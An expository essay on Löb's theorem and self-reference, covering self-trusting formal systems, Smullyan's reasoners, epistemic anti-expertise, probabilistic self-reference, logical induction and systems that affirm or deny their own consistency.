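In Yudkowsky's terms, PA+1 trusts PA, while Self-PA trusts itself. "Trust" here just means having these axioms.

If PA is sound, so is PA+1, because its extra axioms are then all true and its rules preserve truth. PA+1 is also stronger than PA. One of its axioms, "if PA proves ⊥, then ⊥", is equivalent to Con(PA), which PA cannot prove. PA+1 does not prove Con(PA+1), but one could add axioms stating that whatever PA+1 proves is true to get a further system, and so on.

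Löb's argument breaks down for PA+1 at line 11. Let □ refer to proofs in PA, and let A be "0 = 1". Lines 1 to 7 are theorems of PA, so PA+1 has them too. Line 8, □A → A, is one of the new axioms. Lines 9 and 10 follow, so PA+1 proves L. But line 11 is the claim that *PA* proves L, and we haven't shown that, because the proof of L used line 8, which PA does not have. We could repair line 11 by letting □ refer to proofs in PA+1, but line 8 would then be a claim about PA+1, and PA+1 has no such axiom.

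Self-PA has no such gap. Its definition is legitimate because a program that lists axioms can refer to its own text, much as a sentence can refer to its own code. The definition may still look circular, since the axioms mention provability in Self-PA, which depends on those axioms. With □ referring to proofs in Self-PA, line 8 is an axiom and line 11 is correct. All twelve lines are then valid, so Self-PA proves that 0 = 1. The proof uses only one self-trust axiom, the one for "0 = 1".

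The argument from true premises fails because the axiom we added was not true. A true axiom about PA stays true when we add it, because PA itself doesn't change. But adding an axiom about the system it belongs to changes the system it describes. Self-PA proves that 0 = 1, so the axiom "If Self-PA proves that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" is false.

Yudkowsky compares the three systems to calculators on which someone presses "2 + 3". The first, which corresponds to PA, computes 2 + 3 and displays 5. The second, which corresponds to Self-PA, computes what it will itself display. Any answer would be correct, because if it displays 54, then 54 is what it displays. The third, which corresponds to PA+1, computes what the first calculator would display, perhaps by simulating its transistors, and also displays 5.

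The comparison shows that a question about a system's own answer may leave that answer unconstrained, while a question about another system's answer does not. It is less good at showing how Self-PA becomes inconsistent. The calculator that reports its own answer can display only 54 without contradiction, whereas Self-PA proves that 2 + 3 is 54, that it is 5, and that it is every other number. Henkin's sentence resembles the calculator more closely, since it is true if T proves it and false if T does not.

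Yudkowsky draws the moral that people should trust a thought because it follows rules that deserve trust, not because they think it. He presents this as an analogy with the mathematics, and it is only an analogy, since human beings are not formal systems that meet D1, D2 and D3. He also admits that we use induction when we conclude that induction tends to work, and that this may be perfectly valid.

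### A puzzle about unprovable truths

The difference between PA+1 and Self-PA also solves a puzzle that Yudkowsky set readers of a companion piece, *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem*. It uses the deduction theorem, a standard result of classical logic: if assuming H enables T to prove F, then T proves H → F without the assumption. Löb's theorem seems to get us from □C → C to C, so the deduction theorem seems to give, for every sentence C,

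(□C → C) → C

In classical logic, an "if-then" sentence is true whenever its "if" part is false. So if C has no proof, □C is false, which makes □C → C true, and C follows. Every sentence without a proof is therefore true, including 2 = 1, which presumably has no proof.

Löb's theorem requires T to prove □C → C, and the mistake is to assume it instead. If we assume it, we can get as far as line 10, but L then depends on the assumption. D1 allows us to write □L only if T proves L without extra assumptions, so line 11 fails, as it does in PA+1. T does prove □(□C → C) → □C, but this does not imply that 2 = 1.

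### An axiom that asserts its own consistency

Self-PA has infinitely many extra axioms. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay showed how to get a similar result with a single one. Begin with the formula "x is the code of a sentence, and PA together with that sentence is consistent". By Gödel's construction there is a sentence Φ such that PA proves

Φ ↔ Con(PA + Φ)

Φ means "PA together with Φ is consistent". Let T be PA with Φ as an extra axiom. T proves Φ because Φ is one of its axioms, and it proves the equivalence above because PA does. T therefore proves Con(PA + Φ), which is the statement that T is consistent.

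T meets the conditions of Gödel's second theorem because it contains PA and a machine can recognise its axioms, which are those of PA plus one more. Since T also proves its own consistency, the theorem implies that T is inconsistent.

If PA + Φ is inconsistent, PA proves that Φ is false. We should expect this, because Φ means that PA + Φ is consistent.

A more direct proof starts from the fact, provable in PA, that PA + Φ is consistent exactly when PA does not prove ¬Φ. Hence Φ is equivalent in PA to ¬□¬Φ, and ¬Φ is equivalent to □¬Φ. This makes ¬Φ a Henkin sentence, one that asserts its own provability in PA. By Löb's theorem, PA proves every such sentence, so it proves ¬Φ.

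This makes Φ one of four simple self-referential sentences whose fate in PA the theorems settle. The table assumes that PA is sound.

| What the sentence means | What it is equivalent to in PA | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "PA does not prove me" | Con(PA) | True, but PA does not prove it |
| "PA proves me" | 0 = 0 | True, and PA proves it |
| "PA proves my negation" | ¬Con(PA) | False, but PA does not refute it |
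| "PA does not prove my negation" | 0 = 1 | False, and PA refutes it |

PA does not prove its own consistency, and strengthening it with Con(PA) only gives a new system that does not prove its own consistency either. Φ is an attempt to get around this by asserting in advance the consistency of the system formed by adding Φ to PA. Adding Φ produces a contradiction, so a system of this kind cannot even assume its own consistency without becoming inconsistent.

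### Is it really fatal for a system to assert its own soundness?

*The Cartoon Guide* opens with the claim that a mathematical system "cannot assert its own soundness without becoming inconsistent". In March 2023 a LessWrong user objected that this is not Löb's theorem, which is that if T proves □A → A, then T proves A. The theorem does not refer to soundness or inconsistency, and the user suspected that deriving the opening claim from it required an extra assumption.

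To assert its own soundness, T must have □A → A as an axiom or a theorem for every sentence A. Taking A to be 0 = 1 gives □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1. By Löb's theorem, T then proves that 0 = 1. Since T also proves that 0 is not 1, it is inconsistent.

Substituting a falsehood F for A in the theorem □(□A → A) → □A gives □¬□F → □F, which means that if T proves that it does not prove F, then it does prove F. In the discussion, the objector tried the same substitution but concluded that if T proves that it does not prove F, then it does not prove F. That result would be reassuring, but the objector reached it by adding a step from □A to A at the end, which assumes the principle in dispute.

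We can trust Löb's theorem even though systems like PA, which can prove it, cannot establish that they are sound. The objector also worried that this makes the theorem undermine itself, but accepting a proof doesn't require accepting that everything the system might ever prove is true. Löb's proof has twelve lines, each of which we can check, and none relies on the claim that T is sound.

The objector would have been right to resist some stronger readings of the sentence. Löb's theorem does not imply that PA is unsound, or that we cannot assert PA's soundness in another system, such as PA+1. It also applies only to systems that meet the derivability conditions. Strictly speaking, PA cannot state its own soundness in a single sentence, because that would require a truth formula W for which PA proves W(⌜A⌝) ↔ A for every A. Such a formula would meet D1, D2 and D3, and PA would prove W(⌜A⌝)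 → A for every A, so by Löb's theorem it would prove every sentence. The list of sentences □A → A is the closest PA can come to stating its soundness.

Priest's more radical response is to change the logic. To prove something is to establish it, so "if A is provable, then A" seems true by the meaning of "prove", and we should expect a good theory of arithmetic to include every instance. Priest points to theories that do. They are built on paraconsistent logics, which lack explosion, and they prove every arithmetical truth but also some contradictions, including Gödel's sentence G and its negation. They give up modus ponens, the rule that takes us from A and "if A then B" to B, so Löb's argument fails in them at steps such as line 12. Priest reports that nobody yet knows whether these theories prove Henkin's sentence.

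Few mathematicians would want to give up modus ponens, though Priest replies that all the standard results of number theory remain provable without it. These theories fit the sentence in *The Cartoon Guide*, since they assert their own soundness and are inconsistent. But they do not prove everything, so the inconsistency does not make them useless.

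## Reasoners who judge their own beliefs

In *Logicians Who Reason About Themselves*, the American logician Raymond Smullyan (1986) studied imaginary thinkers whose beliefs behave like the theorems of a formal system. He called them reasoners. His puzzle book *Forever Undecided* uses reasoners to arrive at Gödel's and Löb's theorems through stories about islands, doctors and theology professors.

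### Four types of reasoner

Let Bp mean that a reasoner believes p at some time, whether past, present or future. Smullyan defines four main types, and each keeps the conditions of the type before it:

- Type 1: she believes every tautology (a sentence that is true by its logical form alone, such as "it is raining or it is not raining"), and if she believes p and "if p, then q", she believes q.
- Type 2: she also believes that her beliefs work this way. For all p and q, she believes (Bp and B(p → q)) → Bq.
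- Type 3: whenever she believes p, she also believes Bp.
- Type 4: she believes that she has this habit. For every p, she believes Bp → BBp.

If we replace belief with proof, the conditions added at types 2, 3 and 4 are the derivability conditions D2, D1 and D3, so PA is a type 4 system. Smullyan stops there because a type 4 reasoner already believes she is of type 4. She can prove about herself whatever we can prove about all type 4 reasoners using only the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if".

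### How belief in one's own consistency can destroy it

On the Island of Knights and Knaves, every native is either a knight, who makes only true statements, or a knave, who makes only false ones. A type 4 reasoner arrives, believing these rules. She also believes that she is consistent, meaning that she will never believe both a sentence and its negation. A native tells her: "You will never believe that I am a knight." She reasons as follows:

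1. Suppose I come to believe that he is a knight. Then I will believe what he said, so I will believe that I don't believe he is a knight.
2. I will also believe that I *do* believe he is a knight, because I always know what I believe.
3. So if I ever believe that he is a knight, I will be inconsistent.
4. I am consistent, so I will never believe that he is a knight.
5. That is exactly what he said, so he is a knight.

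She now believes that he is a knight, and she knows that she believes it. But he said that she never would, so she also concludes that he is a knave, which makes her inconsistent.

She uses her belief in her own consistency only at line 4. Without that belief, she could have stopped safely at line 3. From outside the story, we can conclude more than she can. If she is consistent, then by line 3 she never believes the native is a knight, so his statement is true. She cannot conclude this herself without making his statement false.

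The native corresponds to Gödel's sentence G, which means "PA does not prove G". The reasoner can escape in one way that PA cannot, by no longer believing the rules of the island. PA cannot reject the equivalence between G and "PA does not prove G", because that equivalence is a theorem of PA.

### Conceit, modesty and self-doubt

Smullyan calls a reasoner conceited if, for every p, she believes that if she ever believes p, then p is true. A conceited reasoner needs only the abilities of type 1 to form a false belief about the same native. She reasons that if he were a knave, his statement would be false, so she would come to believe that he is a knight. Because she thinks she is never wrong, she infers that he would then be a knight, and concludes that he must be one. But he said she would never believe this, so his statement is false and, if the rules of the island hold, he is a knave.

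Even if the rules do not hold, she ends up with a false belief. She has decided that he is a knight, so she accepts his statement and believes that she does not believe he is a knight, although she does. Smullyan calls this condition "peculiar". A type 1 reasoner can be in it without contradiction because she may not notice what she believes, but it makes a type 3 reasoner inconsistent.

A modest reasoner believes "if I believe p, then p is true" only when she believes p. By Löb's theorem, PA is modest in this sense. The name is a little misleading, since people who are modest in the ordinary sense can still think that a belief they might form tomorrow would be true. A modest reasoner cannot consistently believe that she is consistent, even if she is only of type 1 and never meets a native. The reason is the same one by which Gödel's second theorem follows from Löb's.

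Suppose a reasoner always knows what she believes and fears that believing in her own consistency would make her inconsistent. Her fear, whatever its cause, is enough to make this true. If she comes to believe that she is consistent, she will know that she believes it and infer that she is inconsistent. She will then hold two contradictory beliefs, which makes her inconsistent.

A reasoner can also believe that she is inconsistent when she is not. Suppose a native tells a type 4 reasoner, "If I am a knight, you will believe that I am a knave." A knave could not say this, because an "if-then" statement with a false "if" part is true. So she concludes that he is a knight and that she will believe he is a knave. She knows that she believes he is a knight, so she expects to hold contradictory beliefs. She will if the rules of the island hold, but if they do not, she may never come to believe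 that he is a knave, and she can remain consistent despite believing otherwise.

A reasoner who believes that she is inconsistent has at least one false belief. Either she is wrong about being inconsistent, or she believes an absurdity, which is false. Smullyan calls a reasoner stable if she believes p whenever she believes that she believes p. A stable reasoner who believes that she is inconsistent really is inconsistent, so a consistent reasoner who believes this must be unstable. *Forever Undecided* shows that a type 4 reasoner who is modest, stable and consistent can never decide whether she is consistent.

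### How confident can we be that we are wrong?

Smullyan's reasoners either believe a sentence or do not, but people can be more or less confident, including about their own judgement. In *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid*, Egan and Elga (2005) distinguish unreliable judgement, which does not track the truth particularly well, from anti-reliable judgement, which tends to be wrong. We should ignore an unreliable compass that points in random directions, but we can navigate perfectly well with an anti-reliable one that always points south, once we know that it does.

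An anti-expert on p believes p if and only if p is false. The philosopher Roy Sorensen observed that no consistent person who knows exactly what she believes can believe she is an anti-expert, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* explains. If she believes p and knows that she does, being an anti-expert would require p to be false, which she does not believe.

Egan and Elga extend this to degrees of belief, or credences. Let c be her credence in p, and count her as believing p if c is greater than 1/2. Assume that her credences are coherent, which means that they obey the laws of probability, and that she is certain what they are. Then:

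- If c is greater than 1/2, she is certain that she believes p. She is an anti-expert only if p is false, so her credence that she is one is 1 − c, which is less than 1/2.
- If c is 1/2 or less, she is certain that she does not believe p. She is an anti-expert only if p is true, so her credence that she is one is c, which is at most 1/2.

Either way, she can be at most 50 percent confident that she is an anti-expert on p, and only when she is exactly undecided about p.

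The 50 percent figure depends on what counts as believing. If believing p requires a credence above 0.9, the limit rises to 90 percent. Someone with a credence of 0.85 then does not believe p, and she can coherently be 85 percent confident that she is an anti-expert. But she is fairly sure that p is true, and she counts as an anti-expert mainly because her confidence falls short of a demanding standard for belief.

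The same difficulty arises with much milder self-doubt. Suppose someone is more than 99 percent confident of q and knows that she is. She cannot coherently give even a 5 percent chance to the possibility that she is this confident and q is false. She would then have to be at least 5 percent confident that q is false, and so at most 95 percent confident that q is true.

### Does she know her own credences?

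The derivation assumes that she is certain whether her credence is above or below 1/2, but people often aren't. An employer may sincerely think he considers two candidates equally likely to do well, while his decisions consistently favour one of them.

A little uncertainty of this kind raises the limit only a little. Suppose she gives a probability of at most e to being wrong about whether she believes p. If she believes p, she can be an anti-expert only if p is false or she is wrong about her belief. She gives the first a probability below 1/2 and the second at most e, so her credence that she is an anti-expert is below 1/2 + e. If she does not believe p, by the same reasoning her credence is at most 1/2 + e. Someone who is 90 percent sure whether she believes p can therefore be at most 60 percent confident that she is an anti-expert.

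Abandoning the assumption entirely would not help someone who wants to correct her opinions, since she first needs a good idea of what they are. It may also cause new problems. *Knowledge of One's Own Credences* (2025) starts from a puzzle that goes back to the philosopher David Hume. Suppose she has a credence of 0.95 in p but is not certain that this is her credence. By a standard rule of probability, her credence in p then falls below 0.95, and uncertainty about that assessment can lower it further. The argument assumes that the other credences she might have average less than 0.95, which is plausible because there is far more room below 0.95 than above it.

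### What to do when the evidence points to anti-expertise

Suppose a walker's hunches about which way to turn have been wrong nine times out of ten, and she now has a hunch that the village is to the left. She can reverse the hunch, as she would the reading of the compass that points south, and become 90 percent confident that the village is to the right. She is then only 10 percent confident that her new opinion is wrong, which is well within the limit. She has fully accounted for the evidence against her hunches without believing that her considered opinion is anti-reliable.

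Egan and Elga recommend something close to this. They think she should stay coherent, keep track of her credences, and conclude that she *has been* an anti-expert, which should lead her to change her mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that if only her past self was an anti-expert, she has no reason to revise her present view. She would have to revise without a reason, ignore the evidence, or call her present self unreliable, which would make her incoherent.

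The walker seems to escape this trilemma. Her hunch differs from her considered opinion, and the fact that she had the hunch is evidence about where the village is. The same goes for a doctor who diagnoses an embolism and then realises that she has not slept for 36 hours. Her diagnosis is weaker evidence than a rested doctor's would be, so she has a reason to lower her confidence and check her work. But part of the objection survives, because just before she revises, she has a high credence that she thinks is too high. The laws of probability rule this state out for someone who knows her own credences, yet it would seem irrational for her not to be in it.

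The escape also fails when the problem affects whatever opinion the reasoner ends up with. The philosopher Earl Conee imagined a device that makes people believe their brains are in a certain state exactly when they are not. A neurologist watches many successful trials, becomes confident the device works, and has it placed on her own head. If she believes her brain is in that state, she has strong evidence that it is not, and if she does not believe it, she has strong evidence that it is.

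*A New Anti-Expertise Dilemma*, by Raleigh, recounts that Conee thought she should suspend judgement about whether her brain is in the state. She would know that she does not believe it is, and that if she does not believe it is, then it is. But she may decline to draw the conclusion that it is. Sorensen thought this set too low a standard for rationality, because the inference is so obvious. He thought she should refuse to believe that the device works on her, however strong the evidence. That keeps her consistent, but she must discount evidence that she would accept about anyone else.

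Raleigh argues that a thinker cannot always refuse the evidence. The thought "I am not in this total current mental state" is false if she believes it, because "this" picks out the state she is in, including all her beliefs. Raleigh uses thoughts of this kind to construct an unstable situation that she can recognise by reasoning alone, without relying on a device whose track record she could question.

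*Rationally self-ascribed anti-expertise* (Bommarito 2010) replies differently, describing cases in which real people become more rational by regarding themselves as anti-experts. These cases are compatible with the 50 percent limit, which applies only to coherent thinkers. Someone whose credences already break the laws of probability may do better to admit that she is usually wrong than to deny it for the sake of coherence.

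### Probabilities that describe themselves

By Löb's theorem, a system that proves "if I prove A, then A" also proves A. A reasoner might avoid this result by being nearly certain of her own reliability instead of completely certain. The forum post *Trusting Yourself (Formally)* asks whether an AI could be 99 percent confident of its own correctness. It considers a program that expects to be perfectly calibrated, so that among the cases where it will give A a probability of p, it expects A to be true in a fraction p of them. When p is 1, the program is certain that whatever it becomes certain of is true, and the post suggests that Löb's argument would then force it to believe A. The post proposes allowing the fraction to differ from p by up to 0.01, but leaves open whether this is enough to avoid a contradiction.

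Paul Christiano and colleagues proved a precise result of a related kind in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013). Start with a consistent theory that contains enough arithmetic to code its own sentences, and add a symbol P for "the probability of". Then there is a coherent way to assign probabilities to all the sentences of the enlarged language, including those that mention P. It gives the theory's axioms probability 1, and for every sentence A and all fractions a and b:

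if a < P(A) < b, then P("a < P(A) < b") = 1

In other words, the assignment gives probability 1 to every true statement that one of its own probabilities lies strictly between two fractions.

A sentence L that means "the probability of L is less than 1/2" shows how it avoids paradox. If P(L) were less than 1/2, the principle would make that certain, and since that is what L means, P(L) would be 1. If P(L) were greater than 1/2, that would be certain too, and P(L) would be 0. So P(L) is exactly 1/2. The principle allows certainty that P(L) lies between 0.499 and 0.501, but not certainty about whether it is just below 1/2, which the assignment gives a probability of 1/2.

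This result is about self-knowledge and does not imply that sentences with high probability are usually true. The proof shows that a suitable assignment exists, but no program could compute one. The assignment also cannot be certain all at once that it satisfies the principle, is coherent, and gives the axioms probability 1. To see why, let M be the sentence "the probability of M is less than 1". By the reasoning used for L, P(M) must be 1, so the assignment is certain that P(M) is less than 1. If it were also certain of the principle, it would be certain that "P(M) is less than 1" has probability 1. That sentence is M, so it would be certain that P(M) is 1, which contradicts its certainty that P(M) is less than 1.

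### Trusting one's later beliefs

*Logical Induction* describes a procedure that a computer can, in principle, run. The procedure assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises them every day. It treats each probability as the price of a bet that pays one dollar if the sentence is true. No trader who uses a reasonably fast program may be able to make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited loss. The rest of the procedure's behaviour follows from this requirement.

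One consequence is that, in the long run, the probability the procedure gives a sentence today is close to the probability it expects to give that sentence on a chosen later day. This alone does not mean that the procedure trusts its later beliefs. Suppose it gave a sentence a probability of 1/2 and was sure that it would later learn the answer but then assign 0 if the sentence was true and 1 if it was false. Its expected later probability would still be 1/2.

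*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* explains why we can't expect a procedure to genuinely trust its later probabilities. Such trust would mean that, on learning that its later probability for A will be above p, the procedure gives A a probability of at least p today. Let A mean "my later probability for A will be less than p". If the procedure learns that its later probability will be above p, it can work out that A is false and should give it a probability near 0. It can do better than its later self because it has precise information about the later probability, which its later self lacks when assigning it.

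The theorem therefore replaces the sharp test "is the later probability above p?" with a blurred one. Let I be 0 if the later probability is p or less, let it rise steadily to 1 over a short range above p, and let it stay at 1 after that. Let V be 1 if A is true and 0 if it is false. Writing E for the procedure's expectation today, the theorem states that

E(V × I) ≥ p × E(I)

holds apart from a shortfall that shrinks to zero as the days go by. It covers any sequence of sentences, thresholds and blurring ranges that a fast program can generate, one for each day, and any suitable rule for choosing the later day. Roughly, when the procedure expects to become more than p confident of a sentence, it already thinks that such confidence would be right at least a fraction p of the time.

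The theorem gives no useful estimate of how long this takes, so on any particular day the procedure may trust itself far too little. It also places almost no constraint on how the procedure treats unlikely events. If the procedure assigns almost no probability to its later probability being above p, both sides of the inequality are close to zero, and the inequality holds whatever probability the procedure would assign if this happened.

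The procedure also learns to trust the bounded consistency of PA, and of stronger theories such as ZFC, if they are consistent. *Logical Induction* considers the objection that such beliefs are about computations that search for contradictions, not about the axioms themselves. The objection has some merit, since the procedure learns that a search will keep finding nothing, much as we might learn that a coin always lands heads without knowing why. The result about PA also assumes that PA is consistent, so it offers no independent reassurance to someone who doubts that.

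### Where beliefs are not like theorems

Smullyan's type 1 reasoner believes infinitely many tautologies, which, as *Forever Undecided* admits, requires "something like immortality". Coherent credences are just as demanding, because they must give every tautology a probability of 1. Real people do not believe everything that follows from their beliefs, and if they hold contradictory beliefs about the date of a meeting, they do not go on to believe every other proposition.

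Suppose a doctor tells a patient that a cure will work if she believes it will. By Löb's theorem, a type 4 reasoner who has Gödel's self-referential sentences available will come to believe that the cure works because she trusts the doctor. A real patient can accept what the doctor says and still not know whether she will ever believe in the cure.

People can also change their minds, but Smullyan's definitions treat beliefs like proofs, which are permanent. A reasoner counts as inconsistent if she believes p on Monday and its negation on Friday, even if she gave up p on Wednesday. By this standard, anyone who has ever corrected a mistake is inconsistent. After the native told her that she would never believe he was a knight, a sensible visitor would notice that her beliefs lead to a contradiction and start to doubt the rules of the island. Smullyan makes this point about an earlier version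 of the puzzle, and has to stipulate that the reasoner keeps believing the rules.

Finally, people often know what they do *not* believe. Socrates was confident that he did not know what virtue was, and avoided believing any particular answer. But a modest, consistent type 4 reasoner cannot believe of any sentence that she does not believe it, just as a consistent system that meets Gödel's conditions cannot prove of any sentence that it has no proof. Knowing that a sentence is not a theorem requires ruling out every possible proof, however long, whereas I only need to consider what I think now to know that I do not believe the number of stars is even.

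## Systems that affirm or deny their own consistency

One of Smullyan's reasoners is consistent but believes that she is inconsistent. Some consistent formal systems likewise prove their own inconsistency, and a few very weak ones prove their own consistency. In the table below, a system T affirms its consistency if it proves Con(T) and denies it if it proves ¬Con(T).

| | Affirms its consistency | Denies its consistency |
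|---|---|---|
| **Consistent** | Some theories too weak to prove that every number has a successor | PA + ¬Con(PA), if PA is consistent |
| **Inconsistent** | PA + Φ, where Φ means "PA together with Φ is consistent" | PA + "0 = 1" |

By explosion, an inconsistent system proves every sentence in its language, so it belongs in both cells of the bottom row if that language can express the system's consistency. If PA is sound, it belongs in neither column, because it proves neither Con(PA) nor the false sentence ¬Con(PA).

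### A consistent system that proves it is inconsistent

Let T be PA with ¬Con(PA) as an extra axiom. In *A Theory That Proves Its Own Inconsistency*, Yan Sheng shows that T is consistent if PA is, and that T nevertheless proves ¬Con(T).

Suppose T proved a contradiction. Then ¬Con(PA) would lead to a contradiction in PA, so PA would prove Con(PA). By Gödel's second theorem, PA can prove Con(PA) only if PA is inconsistent. So if PA is consistent, T is too.

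Every axiom of PA is also an axiom of T, so any proof of 0 = 1 in PA is a proof of 0 = 1 in T. PA can verify this fact about the codes of proofs, so it proves ¬Con(PA) → ¬Con(T). T also proves this implication and has ¬Con(PA) as an axiom, so it proves ¬Con(T). But T is consistent, so ¬Con(T) is false and T is unsound.

Any system that denies its own consistency is unsound, just as a reasoner who believes she is inconsistent must be wrong about something. Such a system may or may not also be inconsistent. T's denial gives us no reason to suspect a contradiction, because it follows in a few lines from an axiom we chose to add.

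A consistent system can also prove false statements about more familiar questions. In an example Sheng credits to Robert Seely, we can suppose without contradiction that ZFC is consistent, that Goldbach's conjecture is true, and that ZFC proves the conjecture false.

### The proof that nobody could write down

T proves that some number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in T, but for each specific number 0, 1, 2, and so on, it also proves that the number does not code such a proof. Logicians call a theory like this ω-inconsistent.

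Gödel's completeness theorem states that every consistent first-order theory has a model, a structure in which all the theory's axioms are true. T therefore has a model, which contains an object c that satisfies the formula "c codes a proof of 0 = 1 in T". This object is not 0, 1, 2 or any other ordinary number, because for each of these numbers, T proves that it does not code such a proof. For each ordinary number n, T also proves that the only numbers up to n are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to n, so c is larger than every ordinary number. Logicians call c a nonstandard number. It has a successor and a predecessor like any other number above 0, but counting down from it one step at a time never reaches 0.

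The "proof" that c codes has either more lines than any ordinary number or a line with more symbols than any ordinary number. It satisfies the arithmetical formula for being a proof, but it is not a finite sequence of formulas.

PA's induction axioms don't rule c out, because they cover only properties that PA's formulas can express, and no formula expresses "ordinary number" in this model. If one did, it would follow by induction that all numbers are ordinary, since zero is ordinary and so is the successor of any ordinary number.

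Sheng also discusses the mathematician John Baez's question of what exactly the ordinary natural numbers are. In ZFC we can define them by requiring induction for every set of numbers, and ZFC proves that this fixes their structure. But if ZFC is consistent, so is ZFC + ¬Con(ZFC), and in a model of that theory the "ordinary" numbers include one that codes a contradiction. So when we call ¬Con(T) false, we rely on an understanding of "finite" that ZFC does not fully determine. We need the same understanding to say what a proof is, so someone who gave it up could no longer ask whether T is consistent in the usual sense.

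### Affirming consistency by adding an axiom

We can make any system A affirm its own consistency by adding an axiom like Φ: "there is no proof of 0 = 1 from A together with this sentence". Willard (2018), in *About the Chasm Separating the Goals of Hilbert's Consistency Program*, credits the logician Stephen Kleene with showing how to encode such axioms. Willard points out that such an axiom is often "entirely useless" because it can make the system inconsistent, as Φ does when added to PA. Willard calls a system self-justifying only if it affirms its own consistency and is consistent.

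We can add the axiom to any system, consistent or not, so it wouldn't reassure anyone who doubted A. The more interesting attempts either change what counts as a proof or weaken the system's arithmetic.

### Changing what counts as provable

Under Rosser's alternative to Pr, a proof counts only if no proof of the negation has a smaller code. Written out, with neg(y) for the code of the negation of the formula with code y, it is

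∃x [Prf(x, y) ∧ ∀z ≤ x ¬Prf(z, neg(y))]

Kurahashi (2019) explains in *Rosser provability and the second incompleteness theorem* that PA proves that the absurdity ⊥ is not provable in this sense. Let k be the code of a proof of ¬⊥ in T. Any x that made ⊥ Rosser-provable must be smaller than k, because otherwise k would be one of the numbers z that the definition excludes. So PA only needs to prove that no number below k codes a proof of ⊥, which it can do by checking each one.

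Passing this check is only weak evidence that T is consistent. A proof of ¬⊥ takes only a few lines, so an inconsistent T will also pass unless a proof of ⊥ comes even earlier in the numbering.

By Löb's theorem, Rosser's predicate cannot satisfy both D2 and D3. Kurahashi reports that it can satisfy either one, or neither, depending on how we number proofs. Andrzej Mostowski found a simpler predicate, which counts a sentence as provable if it has a proof that is not a proof of ⊥. PA trivially proves that ⊥ is not provable in this sense. Mostowski's predicate satisfies D1 and D3 but not D2, because a proof of A and a proof of "if A then ⊥" may both count while the proof of ⊥ that combines them does not.

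*What If Turing Had Preceded Gödel?* (2024) raises the question of why we should not choose a convenient predicate and "declare victory". One answer is that the derivability conditions exclude such predicates, but a critic could reply that logicians adopted those conditions because they yield the theorem. A better answer is that Rosser's predicate and the ordinary one are true of the same sentences only if T is consistent, so we must already believe that T is consistent to read the Rosser sentence as a statement of its consistency. The ordinary sentence is also disputed. In *Provability of Consistency*, Artemov (2026) argues that Con(PA) is not what Hilbert meant by consistency, and that PA can prove the original notion by a selector proof. Such a proof consists of a procedure that yields a separate proof for each case and one proof that the procedure always succeeds.

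### Building consistency into the system

We can also change the system instead of the formula. *Proving Unprovability* (Whittle 2017) describes a variant of PA called PA\*. A proof of A in PA counts as a proof in PA\* only if PA has no equally short or shorter proof of A's negation or of a sentence that A negates. A machine can still check proofs in PA\*, because it only has to search the finitely many texts of the same length or shorter. If PA is consistent, PA\* has exactly the same theorems. PA\* can also prove its own consistency, since a sentence and its negation cannot each have a shorter proof than the other.

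Whittle tests this idea on Frege's system, F. The contradiction that Russell found there comes from Basic Law V, an axiom stating that two concepts have the same extension exactly when the same things fall under them. If we change the definition of proof in F in the same way, we get a consistent variant, F\*. It proves whichever half of Russell's contradiction has the shorter proof in F, or neither half if the proofs are equally short. F can also prove that F\* is consistent, and this counts as a proof in F\* unless F has an equally short or shorter proof of the opposite.

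Whittle calls F\* clearly inadequate. F proves every sentence by explosion, so F\* accepts whichever of A and not-A has the shorter proof. When A is hard to settle, the shortest proof of either will usually go through Russell's contradiction. The proof of A will then be slightly shorter, and F\* will accept A, only because A takes fewer symbols to write than not-A.

So someone who doubts PA can be quite sure that PA\* is consistent, but this gives them no reason to believe its theorems. As Whittle points out, we now want to know whether PA\* would still be consistent without the safeguard. That is the question of whether PA is consistent, and we can no more answer it in PA\* than in PA.

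Solomon Feferman used a related device, which counts a sentence as an axiom of PA only if PA's axioms up to and including that one are consistent together. If PA is consistent, this excludes nothing. PA proves that the system described this way is consistent, because whichever axiom used in a proof comes last in PA's list must have passed the test, so the axioms up to that point cannot yield a contradiction. No general procedure can carry out the test, since it would have to rule out every possible proof of a contradiction. Kurahashi notes that Feferman's predicate satisfies D1 and D2 but not D3. Someone who doubts PA's consistency learns nothing from the proof, because the system it describes would be consistent even if PA were not.

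### Willard's systems without multiplication

Willard keeps an ordinary definition of proof and weakens the arithmetic. PA proves that multiplication is total, meaning that for all x and y there is a z with x × y = z. The systems in Willard (2001), *Self-Verifying Axiom Systems, the Incompleteness Theorem and Related Reflection Principles*, do not prove this. They use operations such as subtraction and division, whose results are never larger than their inputs. These operations can still express that z is the product of x and y. For example, 3 × 4 = 12 can be expressed as "12 divided by 3 is 4, and 11 divided by 3, rounded down, is less than 4."

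In an efficient coding, a text's code has about as many binary digits as the text has symbols. Joining two texts adds their lengths, so it roughly multiplies their codes. D2 requires T to prove that a proof of "if A then B" and a proof of A can be joined into a proof of B. If T cannot prove that products exist, it may not be able to prove that the joined proof has a code.

But giving up multiplication is not enough. Pudlák showed that no consistent system with machine-recognisable axioms can prove its own consistency if it contains Robinson's arithmetic, which is roughly PA without induction. Robert Solovay extended the result to systems that treat addition and multiplication only as relations between numbers, as long as these relations obey the usual laws and the system proves that every number has a successor.

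Their method recovers the missing arithmetic. A number x is called small if y + x exists for every number y. The number 1 is small because every number has a successor. If x and x′ are small, so is x + x′, because we can add x to any number and then add x′ to the result. The small numbers are therefore closed under addition, and a similar step gives a narrower class that is also closed under multiplication. If no number codes a contradiction, no number in this class does, and Gödel's argument can then proceed using only these numbers.

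A system can escape this argument by not proving that every number has a successor. Alternatively, it can keep addition and prove a weaker kind of consistency that covers only proofs by semantic tableau. To prove A by this method, we assume not-A and break it down into simpler sentences along the branches of a tree, until every branch contains a contradiction. The method proves the same theorems as ordinary proof, but it has no modus ponens, so a proof cannot establish a lemma once and reuse it. Tableau proofs can therefore be enormously longer than ordinary ones, and a weak system may be unable to prove that every ordinary proof has a tableau counterpart.

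| What the system proves to exist in every case | Can it prove that it has no ordinary proof of 0 = 1? | Can it prove that it has no tableau proof of 0 = 1? |
|---|---|---|
| Neither successors, sums nor products | Some systems can | Some systems can |
| Successors and sums, but not products | No | Some systems can |
| Successors, sums and products | No | No |

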